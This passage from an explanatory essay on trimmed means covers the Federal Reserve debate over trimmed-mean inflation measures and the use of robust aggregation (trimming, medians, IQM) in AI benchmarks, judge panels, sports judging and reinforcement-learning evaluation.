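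The result reversed when Atkinson and colleagues used only periods of positive skew. In those periods, headline inflation moved more reliably towards core, and the coefficient on the trimmed mean was close to zero. To find enough such periods, they had to start the data in 1960 and use somewhat broader spending categories, so this test probably depends heavily on a few inflationary episodes. Positive skew also doesn't always come before a surge in inflation. It rose sharply in 2012, but inflation then stayed close to 2%.

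The 24/31 rule is unbiased only when price changes skew to the left by about as much as they did in the past. By February 2026, the average skew over 12 months was roughly zero, which was already enough to bias the trimmed mean. The gap between headline inflation and the trimmed mean had widened by 0.7 percentage points since December 2024, and goods other than food and energy accounted for 0.6 points of that. If tariffs cause only a one-time rise in prices, Atkinson and colleagues expect the skew to fade and the trimmed mean to become reliable again. They warned that a low trimmed mean might not be strong evidence of falling inflation, but they did not conclude that inflation was stuck near 3%.

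In August they moved the start of the period that determines the cut-offs from 1977 to 1967. This brings in more of the inflation of the 1970s, when price changes often skewed to the right. The best cut-offs then become almost symmetric, at 19% from the bottom and 20% from the top. For the 12 months to June 2026, the new rule gave 2.6% and the old one gave 2.2%.

The old and new rules performed about equally well on historical data. From July 2009 to November 2025, a period not used to set either rule's cut-offs, the typical monthly distance from the trend was 0.068 percentage points for the new rule and 0.070 for the old. The new rule picked up the 2021 surge earlier, but the old one better captured the slow decline in inflation from the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s. Atkinson and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive and recommended giving more weight to the new rule as long as the skew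 remains high.

### Warsh's case for "trimmed averages"

By then the choice of estimator had become a public dispute. On 21 April 2026, Kevin Warsh, the nominee for chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. According to Rev's transcript, *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*, a senator asked whether tariffs explained why inflation was above the Fed's 2% target. Warsh disagreed, and called the inflation data "quite imperfect". He described core inflation as a "rough swag", or crude guess, that the Fed no longer had to rely on. He wanted to know the underlying rate, without one-time changes in particular prices. According to The Spokesman-Review, he said he preferred "trimmed averages where we take out all of the tail risks".

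A trimmed mean removes extreme price changes to limit their effect on the estimate, but those changes have already happened and households have already paid for them. Trimming does not reduce tail risk, which in finance is the risk of a rare and costly event in the future.

There are good arguments for Warsh's preference. A trimmed mean excludes whichever prices are extreme in a given month, and the most volatile prices are not always those of food and energy. Some evidence also suggests that it tracks unused capacity in the economy more closely than core inflation does. But Brookings points out that trimmed measures exclude much of the effect of tariffs and of the energy shock from the war in Iran. Even if these price increases happen only once, they can lead people to expect more inflation. Changing the measure after five years of above-target inflation could also damage the Fed's credibility.

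The choice of measure made a large difference in 2026. Fortune's *Kevin Warsh's first big press conference shines a spotlight on confusion* (2026) asked whether inflation was 3.7% or 2.2%. In the 12 months to May, headline inflation was 4.1%, core inflation 3.4% and the Dallas trimmed mean 2.4%. The trimmed mean drops 55% of the weight each month, so by the formula for the gap, the dropped price changes must have averaged an annual rate of roughly 5.5% for headline inflation to reach 4.1%.

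### Waller's three goods

In October 2021, during the earlier inflation surge, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller gave a simple example of how trimming can go wrong. *The Economic Outlook and a Cautionary Tale on “Idiosyncratic” Price Changes* (Waller, 2021) describes an economy with three equally important goods. In the first year, the price of good A rises by 5% and the other two prices rise by 2%. In the second year good B has the 5% increase, and in the third year good C.

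| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good A | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Good B | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Good C | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Some good has a 5% increase every year, so inflation is 3%, but the trimmed mean is 2% because it drops each increase as if it were a one-off. A central bank relying on the trimmed mean would wrongly think it had met a 2% target. Waller noted that other common ways of discounting the increase lead to the same error, such as excluding good A by name, calling its increase temporary, or observing that two thirds of prices rose by only 2%. These are all accurate about good A in the first year, but they understate inflation.

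After three years, every price has risen by about 9.2% (1.05 × 1.02 × 1.02 = 1.092), but three trimmed readings of 2% compound to only 6.1%. The bias arises because trimming comes before averaging over time. If a statistician instead computed each good's three-year increase first and then trimmed, all three values would be 9.2% and trimming would have no effect.

The size of the bias depends on how much weight is trimmed. Waller's version removes one good from each end, or a third of the weight. An 8% trim from each end would remove only part of the weight of the good with the 5% increase and would give 2.9%, while the Dallas rule would give 2.2%. Trimming excludes the extra increase completely only if it cuts at least as much weight from the top as jumps in each period. This can easily happen in a real index with many small components.

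In the same speech, Waller said he still expected the surge to be temporary, although he was greatly concerned that it might not be. By July 2026 his objection had become more specific. In *Monetary Policy at a Crossroads*, Waller (2026) noted that alternative inflation measures are sensitive to how they are calculated, and he cited the Dallas Fed's own warning about skew.

### Rupert's reply

Rupert accepts that Waller's example is valid but thinks an asymmetric trim can correct the bias, because rotating increases produce a persistently skewed distribution. He cites Brazil, New Zealand and the Dallas Fed as examples. In Waller's economy, any trim that takes twice as much weight from the bottom as from the top, such as 20% and 10%, gives exactly 3%. But the Dallas Fed's correction goes in the opposite direction, so a statistician would have to know which kind of economy the data came from.

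Rupert also defends trimming mechanically, without judging which extreme price changes are informative. His reason is that every price change contains something specific to its own market, and nobody can tell from one month's data how much.

His main reply is empirical. The CPI is skewed slightly to the left on average, with a skewness coefficient of about −0.2, the opposite of Waller's case. Over the three years before his August 2026 article, headline CPI inflation averaged 3.02% and the trimmed mean 3.01%. This is good evidence that trimming caused no lasting bias in the CPI during those years. But they leave out 2021, when the Cleveland Fed's researchers estimated that the trimmed and median CPI were about one percentage point too low, so they do not show that the gap will stay small in the next surge.

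Rupert then tested whether the discarded price changes help to predict the trend. Holding the current trend fixed, he found that the gap between headline inflation and the trimmed mean had almost no predictive value. Because this test pools all months, it could hide the periods that matter most. The Dallas Fed's regressions also favoured the trimmed mean in general, and the result reversed only when the skew was positive.

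Rupert's other argument is less convincing. He says that Waller's example requires a hidden common force that pushes prices in the same direction, and he finds only weak common movement among CPI components. But the prices in Waller's example rise one at a time. If 41 goods took turns in this way, the correlation between any two of them would be −1/40, and someone looking for a common factor would find almost nothing. The left skew of the CPI is the direct evidence against Waller's pattern.

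### Later estimates

As chairman, Warsh used a different measure. In August 2026, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026) still described the goal as finding a trend "unaffected by idiosyncratic factors", but did not cite a trimmed mean. Warsh reported that 54% of the goods and services in the PCE basket had risen in price by more than 3% over 12 months, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. He concluded that recent data did not show a meaningful improvement in the trend.

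Counting the share of the basket that rose by more than 3% also limits the influence of extremes, since a price that rises by 385% counts no more than one that rises by 4%. Yet the result was less reassuring than the Dallas trimmed mean, which was 2.2% for the 12 months to June. If 54% of the basket rose by more than 3%, the middle component did too. Timing may explain part of the difference. A price that jumps once a year and otherwise stays flat can rise by more than 3% over 12 months, but a monthly trim is likely to remove it in the month when it jumps.

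In November, the Boston Fed's *Cutting through the Noise* (2026) examined how much the old cut-offs matter. Christopher Cotton and Benjamin Grzyb used 201 spending categories and calculated three alternatives to the Dallas measure. The first corrects the published rate for bias according to current economic conditions. The second refits the cut-offs to nearly 50 years of data, and the third refits them to the most recent ten years. For the 12 months to September 2026, the three ranged from 2.3% to 2.5%, compared with 2.3% for the Dallas measure and 3.1% for core inflation.

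These results suggest that outdated cut-offs explain at most a quarter of the gap between the Dallas measure and core inflation. They are not conclusive, because Boston Fed researchers fitted the new cut-offs to a trend calculated as a 36-month centred average, which requires 18 months of later data. The last month they could use was March 2025, so most of the recent change in skew came too late to affect the cut-offs.

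In December, the economist Claudia Sahm put underlying inflation at a similar 2.5%, based on the broad middle of price changes, and found that it had barely moved in two years (*Stuck in Place*, 2026). That is well below core inflation, but the lack of movement gives little support to the idea that the trend was improving.

### When the distribution of scores changes

The Dallas Fed fitted its trimming rule carefully, and the rule performed well for years after 2009. It failed when goods prices stopped behaving as they had in the data used to set the cut-offs. The distribution of benchmark scores could also shift, and more predictably. When a benchmark is new and hard, systems often fail most tasks and solve a few, which skews the scores to the right. As systems improve, they solve most tasks and fail a few, which skews the scores to the left.

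Trimming then exaggerates progress. Suppose an old system has the hard-task accuracies from the start of this section, and its successor has the easy-task accuracies on the same ten tasks. The mean rises from 24 to 76, a gain of 52 points. The 20% trimmed mean rises from 16.5 to 83.5, a gain of 67 points, and the median rises by 73 points. An asymmetric trim doesn't solve this. Cutting 10% from the bottom and 30% from the top matches the new system's mean exactly, but it understates the old system's mean so much that the gain is 64.5 points.

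An evaluator who wants the trimmed mean to estimate the mean should therefore recheck the gap between them for each new generation of systems. The average gap over many periods or runs also helps show whether the dropped extremes are noise. If they are, high and low extremes should cancel out over time and the average gap should shrink towards zero, as it did for the CPI in Rupert's three years. In Waller's economy, the average gap stays at one percentage point no matter how many periods it covers. The gap would also persist for an AI system that fails badly on a different task in every run, because each failure would look like an outlier but still lower the system's true average.

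## What can be trimmed: answers, tasks and judges' marks

The examples so far involved trimming task scores and price changes, which can take many different values. An evaluator could also trim individual answers, or the marks that several judges give to one answer. The same formula has quite different effects in each case because an extreme value means something different.

### Right-or-wrong items

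Suppose a system answers a share p of the items correctly. Its sorted item scores are a share 1 − p of zeros followed by a share p of ones. As long as p lies between α and 1 − α, an α-trim removes only zeros from the bottom and only ones from the top. That leaves a share p − α of ones out of a total of 1 − 2α, so

trimmed mean = (p − α) / (1 − 2α)

If p is at least 1 − α, the trim removes every 0 and the trimmed mean is 100%. If p is at most α, the trim removes every 1 and the trimmed mean is 0%.

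| Accuracy | 10% trimmed mean | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 30% | 0% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 70% | 100% |
| 70% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system that gets 20% of items wrong has the same IQM as a system that gets 5% wrong. The median shows only whether most answers were right.

When accuracy is between 25% and 75%, trimming right-or-wrong answers only stretches the scale. The IQM doubles every gap between two systems, which can make it look more sensitive than accuracy. But it also doubles the sampling error, so an evaluator who wants more precision still needs more items. With 1,000 independent items, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.45 points, and the corresponding IQM of 90% has one of about 2.9 points.

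Winsorising doesn't help either. When accuracy is between the winsorising limits, zeros are replaced with zeros and ones with ones, so the result is ordinary accuracy. Outside those limits, the score jumps to 0% or 100%. For example, a 10% winsorised mean leaves 89% unchanged but turns 91% into 100%.

This is because 0/1 scores have no outliers in size. A wrong answer counts the same however absurd it is. Graded items can have the same problem if many of them get full marks. Suppose ten answers, marked from 0 to 4, get 0, 2, 3 and seven 4s. The mean is 3.3, and a 20% trim raises it to 3.83 by dropping the two worst answers and two of the perfect ones.

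### Repeated measurements and different tasks

When three judges mark one answer, each mark estimates the quality of that same answer. If two judges give 7 and 8 out of 10 and the other gives 0, the 0 may well be a mistake, and dropping it probably brings the estimate closer to the truth. But when a system scores 70, 80 and 0 on three tasks, each score measures its performance on a different task. The 0 may be accurate, and the other two scores are no evidence against it.

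Repetition can help to tell these cases apart. If a judge marks the answer again and gives it a 7, the 0 was noise. If the system attempts the third task again and still scores 0, it was a fact about the system. (Training runs lie somewhere in between, and the next section deals with them.)

Even among judges, the outlier can be right. If only one of three judges notices that an answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, a median discards that judge's low mark. A large disagreement is therefore a good reason for someone to read the answer, whatever the aggregation rule.

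### Panels of AI judges

Many benchmarks use language models to mark open-ended answers, and some combine the marks of several models. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes how such marks go wrong. A judge may produce output that the scoring software can't read and so records as a zero. Another judge may give nearly everything close to full marks. The average rate of unreadable output was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but it reached 33% for the smallest judge on multilingual prompts.

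To fix this, they replace the mean with the geometric median. Each judge marks an answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, so its marks define a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With a single attribute, it is the ordinary median, which for three judges is the mark left after dropping the highest and lowest.

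To test it, Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three from a pool of 13 open-weight models, replaced some of the marks with bad ones, and measured the typical error against reference marks:

| What replaced the judges' marks | Error of the geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At most 6.4% higher, typically about 0.9% |
| Small unbiased errors around the reference | Slightly higher |
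| Zeros, or the reference marks turned upside down | Within 0.3 points |
| A random mix of the lowest and highest possible marks (30% of cases) | About 19% lower |
| Draws from an extremely heavy-tailed distribution (40% of cases) | 9.2 instead of about 4,951 |

The striking result in the last row matters little in practice, because a simple range check would reject marks in the thousands on a scale that ends at 4. The failures that occurred in the data were zeros, and the choice of estimator mattered much less for those. An evaluator can also detect unreadable output and ask the judge again. The best practical argument for the robust estimate is that it does little harm when the judges work properly and limits the damage from unanticipated failures.

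The median only works if most of the judges are roughly right, and AI judges tend to be wrong about the same answers. For N judges whose successes and failures have a pairwise correlation of γ, the effective number of independent judges is

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between judges, so three judges count as about 1.5 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise that number much above 2, because it approaches 1 divided by the correlation.

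*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same problem in actual verdicts. On 92 HealthBench items that one decision model had judged wrongly, three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In the main comparison, the median of the three language models never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. The researchers picked that judge using the same data, which favors it somewhat, but taking a median is still a poor substitute for finding out which judge is good.

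*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three AI judges' marks so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't decide a score. If a judge comes from the same vendor as the system under test, the benchmark excludes it and averages the other two marks. *DLawBench* also compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three marks. On the two dimensions that require the most professional judgement, using the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05. The judges therefore often disagreed, but the comparison doesn't show whether the median or the mean is closer to a lawyer's opinion.

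*AGORA* (2026) instead models the judges, estimating parameters for each one and the correlations between them, and computes the item scores from the fitted model. In principle this can correct for a judge who is consistently harsh, whereas a trim uses only the order of the marks on one answer. But the evaluation set has to contain enough information to estimate the parameters.

### Small biases in sports judging

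Sports federations have trimmed judges' marks for decades, and their records show that trimming removes little of a bias that is too small to stand out. Figure skating panels have nine judges. For each element of a programme, the scoring system drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the other seven. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, studied ten seasons of results and found that judges give higher marks to skaters from their own country. They calculated that about 97% of this premium survives the trim for a judge with a typical bias, and 87.5% survives even for a judge at the 95th percentile of bias.

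Suppose nine equally noisy judges mark a performance, one of them adds a tiny premium, and the highest and lowest marks are dropped. That judge's mark has a 7/9 chance of being kept, and each kept mark has a weight of 1/7. The premium therefore raises the expected score by 7/9 × 1/7 = 1/9 of its size, the same as in an untrimmed mean of nine marks. Trimming removes a noticeable part of the bias only when the premium is large enough to make that judge's mark the highest much more often than chance would.

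A dropped mark can still affect the result. In gymnastics, the execution score is the mean of the middle three of five marks, according to *Judging the Judges* (2018). Suppose the honest marks are 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8, for a score of 6.67. If one of the judges who would have given a 7 gives a 10 instead, the trim drops the 10, but the 8 now counts and the score rises to 7. That increase is more than half of the 0.6 by which the ordinary mean would have risen.

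Such effects can decide a close competition. Liu and Shen simulated the ice dance event at the 2026 Winter Olympics with every panel the random draw could have produced. When they assumed that judges disagreed but were unbiased, the French winners kept the title in 66.3% of the draws. When they included the estimated national biases, the French lost the title in 45% to 57% of the draws, depending on how honest disagreement was modelled. Liu and Shen recommend keeping judges from the leading skaters' federations off the panel where possible, as *DLawBench* does by excluding judges from the same vendor.

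Trimming may also change how judges behave. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) compares freeski halfpipe competitions before and after the sport began dropping the highest and lowest marks. Before the change, judges gave their compatriots 0.365 points more than the rest of the panel did, on a 100-point scale. Afterwards, the difference was 0.125 points and no longer statistically significant. A larger panel could explain a reduction of at most 20%, but the difference fell by 66%.

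The evidence is weaker than it seems, since the change (−0.240, standard error 0.168) was not significant either, and the sport introduced an automatic alert for unusual marks at about the same time. If the effect is real, it probably depends on judges' concern for their reputations, because the published results show which marks the trim deleted. That concern would not affect the marks of an AI judge that never sees those results.

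### FLARE's pairwise scores

The scores in *FLARE*, the method for evaluating text-embedding models, fall between the two kinds of data. *FLARE* gives a model seven scores, each measuring how much the model's representation of a text reveals about another model's representation. All seven are meant to reflect the quality of one model, so they resemble judges' marks. But some of the other models process text unusually, and scores involving them can be extreme for reasons unrelated to the model under test.

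The median's average Pearson correlation, which measures agreement in the scores themselves, was barely higher than that of the mean or the 10% trimmed mean. The median was best on only two of the eleven datasets, while the mean was best on five and the trimmed mean on four. Its advantage is much clearer with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the rankings. There the median averaged 0.70, the trimmed mean 0.56 and the mean 0.52, and the median was best or tied for best on nine datasets. The median is therefore a sensible default for picking the best model, but much less clearly so for measuring how far apart the models are.

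In the rankings, the median lost only on the two datasets mentioned earlier. The trimmed mean did best on the scientific abstracts, and the mean did best on the philosophical texts. *FLARE* attributes the second loss to the small size of the dataset, but with 65,067 texts it is the largest of the eleven, so the cause is unclear. It may be chance, since each correlation compares only eight models. When one model at a time was left out, the median's result on the philosophical texts ranged from 0.25 to 0.64.

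### Different systems lose different tasks

When an evaluator trims task scores, each system loses its own best and worst tasks. Here are two systems with scores on the same five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | 20% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| B | 88 | 78 | 68 | 58 | 60 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| A − B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −50 | −8.4 | 2.0 |

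B leads by 8.4 points on the mean, but A leads by 1.3 points on the trimmed mean. Trimming drops tasks 1 and 5 for A but tasks 1 and 4 for B, so A's trimmed mean covers tasks 2, 3 and 4 while B's covers tasks 2, 3 and 5. The 1.3-point gap is therefore due partly to differences between the systems and partly to differences between tasks 4 and 5.

Trimming the paired differences, as in the bottom row, avoids this mismatch because each difference compares the two systems on the same task. A then leads by 2 points. As in the earlier example of ten games, trimming leaves out the one large loss, which is reasonable only if a broken test caused it.

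Trimmed paired differences also can't always produce a ranking. For example, three systems might score (60, 70, 80), (70, 80, 60) and (80, 60, 70) on the same three tasks. If an evaluator drops the highest and lowest difference in each comparison, the second system beats the first by 10 points, the third beats the second by 10, and the first beats the third by 10, although all three have a mean of 70. A leaderboard needs one number per system, so an evaluator can use trimmed differences to compare two systems but can't rely on them to rank many.

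### Faulty items

Trimming right-or-wrong items can't separate wrong answer keys from wrong answers, because both can produce a score of zero. This weakens the argument for trimming on the grounds that benchmarks contain mistakes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a system gets 850 of the 970 valid items right but none of the faulty ones. Its measured accuracy is 85%, against 87.6% on the valid items. Trimming 10% from each end gives 93.75%, so an error of 2.6 points too low becomes one of 6.1 points too high. For a weaker system that gets half of the valid items right, the same trim lowers the measured accuracy from 48.5% to 48.1%, when it should rise to 50%.

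Auditing the items works better because the correction is the same for every system. Auditors check the questions and answer keys, repair or remove the bad ones, and rescore every system on the corrected set. They should not choose which items to check by looking at a favoured system's failures, or they will find the faulty keys that lowered its score and miss the ones that raised it.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* found that random samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contained an average of 0.75 questions whose answer keys an earlier audit had found to be wrong. A 10% trim at each end would discard 20 of the 100 questions to deal with an average of less than one wrong key, and might not remove the affected question.

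The paper's own method avoids most faulty items by choosing questions carefully. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, which gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination is the rate at which this probability rises with ability. Items with low discrimination fail to separate good systems from bad ones, and many of them turn out to have wrong labels. The method proceeds as follows:

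1. Estimate a and b for every item from the results of many existing models (102 in the experiments).
2. Give the new system an item and estimate its ability from the answer.
3. Choose the next item with the highest information at that ability, a² × P × (1 − P).
4. Update the estimate and repeat until the budget runs out.

An item provides the most information when the system has a 50% chance of getting it right. With discrimination a = 1, an item that the system has a 95% chance of getting right provides only 19% as much. The formula also squares discrimination, which keeps most bad items out, so a 100-question test contained only 0.01 mislabelled questions on average.

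Like trimming, this drops the very easy and very hard items, and each system sees different questions. But the ability estimate accounts for the questions' difficulty, so the systems remain comparable. With 100 items, the scores of successive versions of a model during training fluctuated about a third as much as accuracy on random items did. Most of this reduction came from choosing the items, since applying the same ability model to random items reduced the fluctuation only slightly.

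However, the method can't distinguish the difficulty of items that no existing system has solved, and these are the items that will test a stronger new system. The item estimates therefore need regular updates. Because the method measures general ability, it is also unsuitable when the evaluator needs to know how often a system fails on a fixed set of cases.

### Where the weights come from

Price indices take their weights from household spending, which statisticians can measure. Benchmarks rarely have an equivalent. An ordinary average weights each task by its number of questions, which often reflects how easy they were to collect. Equal weights for tasks or categories depend on how the benchmark is divided, so splitting one coding task into three triples its weight relative to each of the others.

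The choice of weights can change a score substantially. If a system gets 90% right on 900 questions in one field and 40% right on 100 questions in another, its accuracy is 85% if every question counts equally and 65% if both fields do. Trimming can't determine which figure is right. The IQM of the individual answers would be 100%.

*The Flaw of Averages* measured such imbalances in multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models. For each model, its method groups questions that the model treats similarly into subdomains. It then calculates a measure called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1. A subdomain with a share w of the items and an accuracy s receives a mass proportional to

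w × exp(−((s − μ) / b)²)

where μ is the overall accuracy and b sets how quickly the mass falls with distance from it. HARMONY is the entropy of these masses, divided by its maximum. It is high when subdomains of similar size have similar accuracy, and low when one subdomain dominates or when accuracies differ widely.

The researchers then removed overly similar questions to rebalance the benchmarks. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, shifted substantially, often by a statistically significant amount. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed comparatively stable. The design may explain part of this difference, because the researchers pruned benchmarks with low HARMONY more heavily.

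Low HARMONY is also not proof that an average is misleading. If a system has the same accuracy in two subdomains that contain 90% and 10% of the items, the average equals its accuracy in each, yet HARMONY is only 0.47. A low value is more useful as a reason to check the subdomain scores than as evidence that the benchmark is flawed.

Rescaling can give tasks different weights, which is easy to overlook. Setting random guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1 multiplies each point by 2 on a two-option test and by 1.33 on a four-option test, so a point on the two-option test counts 1.5 times as much. Rescaling by the lowest and highest observed scores can have a much stronger effect. If those scores are 2 points apart on one task and 40 apart on another, a point on the first task counts as much as 20 points on the second.

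Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared such choices on small models during training. They preferred set-ups whose scores rose steadily with training, stood out clearly from chance and ranked the models consistently. By these criteria, averaging over tasks won 56% of its comparisons with averaging over categories, so the choice made little difference. Two complete set-ups did rank six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, but they differed in five ways, including rescaling and question format, so the reversal can't be attributed to the weights alone. The criteria also measure how clear the signal is, so a set-up can meet them and still give too much weight to tasks that nobody cares about.

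For a system in use, the closest equivalent to spending shares is how often people ask for each kind of task. Weighting tasks by this frequency suits questions about the typical request but is much less suitable for questions about harm, because a rare request can have the worst consequences. An evaluator studying harm may prefer to weight tasks by severity.

The choice of task weights can matter more than the choice between a mean and a trimmed mean. Suppose task 5 in the comparison of A and B accounts for 40% of usage and the other four tasks for 15% each. With these weights, B leads by 18.8 points on the mean and by 15.8 points on the 20% trimmed mean. A's narrow lead on the trimmed mean depended on giving task 5 the same weight as the others.

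Some benchmark developers avoid the problem by not publishing a single score. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with 22 challenges and 95 sub-tasks. Its developers encouraged contributors to develop detailed measures for each task instead of averaging performance into one score. This suits researchers who want to understand a model's strengths and weaknesses, but someone choosing one model for a particular job still has to decide how much each task matters.

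## Trimming across tasks and training runs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers started trimming because they have few training runs and because a single game can dominate their mean scores.

Much reinforcement learning research uses Atari games from the Arcade Learning Environment, a 2013 benchmark. Researchers usually train a separate agent on each game for 200 million frames. Five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 GPU days, according to Agarwal and colleagues, and papers commonly report five runs or fewer. Runs of the same algorithm can differ widely because of the network's random starting weights, the agent's exploratory moves, chance in the game, and even small differences in GPU calculations.

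Atari 100k, a version that needs less compute, has 26 games and allows 100,000 steps on each, or two to three hours of play. Results vary even more between runs because agents have so little data to learn from.

### How reference points create outliers

Human-normalised scores divide by the gap between the human and random-play scores. This gap depends only on the game and the human tester, and it can be very small. The raw scores for 57 games in *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) show how much the size of this gap matters. Agent57 was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games.

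| Game | Random play | Human | Agent57 | Agent57, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 29 | 303 | 135,785 | 496 |
| Double Dunk | −18.6 | −16.4 | 23.9 | 19.3 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −4,203 | 1.01 |

In Double Dunk, the human beat random play by only 2.2 points, so each point adds 0.45 to the normalised score. In Skiing, the best possible score is −3,272, which normalises to 1.08. A perfect Skiing agent would therefore add almost nothing to a mean over 57 games, while James Bond alone makes up 18% of Agent57's mean.

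Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that tests how well agents generalise, had the same problem with a different reference point. Researchers often divided each score by PPO's, an algorithm that most newer methods build on. If PPO scores 1 out of a possible 10 on one game and a new method scores 5, the new method's normalised score is 5. On a game where PPO already scores 8, even a perfect 10 gives only 1.25.

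Agarwal and colleagues found that PPO-normalised scores typically had heavy tails, so the mean depended on a small fraction of the games. They recommended rescaling each game's scores using the estimated lowest and highest possible scores. If the lowest score is 0, the new method's 5 out of 10 becomes 0.5. Because no rescaled score can be much above 1, this removes the outliers before aggregation, and so removes the main reason for trimming.

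### What 100 runs per game revealed

On Atari, researchers had mostly dealt with outliers by reporting the median of the game averages. To find out how reliable this was with few runs, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 Atari 100k games, whereas earlier papers had mostly used three or five runs. They then drew many small sets of runs from the 100 and calculated the median that a paper would have reported from each set.

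These medians varied so much that some published comparisons were probably wrong. For example, OTR was ahead of DER in the published figures, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

The medians were also biased. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.6 on another, while on a third it scores 0 in half of its runs and 1 in the other half. The expected scores are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the sample median is either 0.2 or 0.6, and it averages 0.4. If the steady scores were 0.4 and 0.9 instead, the true median would still be 0.5, but the sample median would average 0.65, so the bias would be upward.

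In the real data, too, the size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. For SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 advantage over a version of DrQ. Two algorithms can therefore appear to differ partly because the bias affects them differently.

More runs would solve this, but the median needed about 50 to 100 per game. One test compared SPR with a copy whose scores the researchers had raised by a fixed percentage. With medians, they needed 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% one. Even with no real difference, two sets of 100 runs could differ by as much as 20%.

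Some errors came from mismatched scoring methods rather than the number of runs, and trimming can't correct them. CURL had appeared better than DER, but its published scores used the maximum over several evaluations instead of performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL.

### The IQM over pooled runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing the IQM over all runs on all games. With five runs on each of 26 games, this drops about 32 of the 130 scores at each end. In the Atari 100k experiment, the IQM had much narrower confidence intervals and considerably less bias than the median, and it detected improvements with far fewer runs.

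The intervals come from a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game separately, draw as many runs as the original experiment had, with replacement.
2. Calculate the IQM of this new table of scores.
3. Repeat many times, and take the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

To check this, they trained DER 100 more times. They then built intervals from 10,000 small samples and counted how many contained the value calculated from all 200 runs. The intervals worked well with as few as ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

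Such an interval covers only random variation between training runs. The bootstrap treats the set of games as fixed, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about how the agent would do on other games. A narrow interval also isn't evidence about the games whose runs the IQM drops.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting other measures alongside the IQM, including performance profiles. A performance profile is a curve showing the share of all runs that score above each threshold. The median of the pooled runs is the point where the curve crosses 50%, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean. A single extreme run has little effect on the curve because it can move it by at most one run's share at any threshold.

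The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target, usually the human score of 1. Scores above the target count as a shortfall of 0, so they can't offset low scores on other games. An agent that scores 0.4, 0.9 and 12 on three games has shortfalls of 0.6, 0.1 and 0, so its optimality gap is 0.23.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of another on the same game, averaged over games. It ignores the size of the difference, so improving every score by 1% counts as much as doubling it.

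### Different metrics, different rankings

When Agarwal and colleagues applied these measures to published results on 55 Atari games, the order of the algorithms depended on the measure. Newer algorithms typically scored higher on the median and the IQM, but seemed to do worse on games where they were below human level. IQN had a larger share of runs than Rainbow above score thresholds of 2 or more, but a smaller share above lower thresholds. Which of the two is better overall depends on how much weight one gives to each range of scores.

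Several claimed improvements also looked doubtful. M-IQN's reported median was higher than Rainbow's, but the intervals overlapped heavily. On Procgen, the probability that UCB-DrAC improved on the earlier method PLR was only 40–50%. On six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten.

Reporting the IQM with bootstrap intervals has since become common. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to show that every agent they tested did worse on modified, mostly simplified versions of the Atari games it had trained on. They normalised by expert human scores, so a score of 1 in their results may not represent the same level of play as a 1 in other papers.

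The interquartile mean (IQM) was still the headline score on Atari 100k in November 2026. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of the BBF algorithm and raised its IQM from 0.84 to 0.96. The combined agent beat BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. If the two agents were equally good, the combined agent would still win at least 15 games about 28% of the time, so the higher IQM is not good evidence that it is better on most games. In the paper's performance profile, the combined agent's advantage was clearest on games of medium difficulty, which the IQM weights most heavily.

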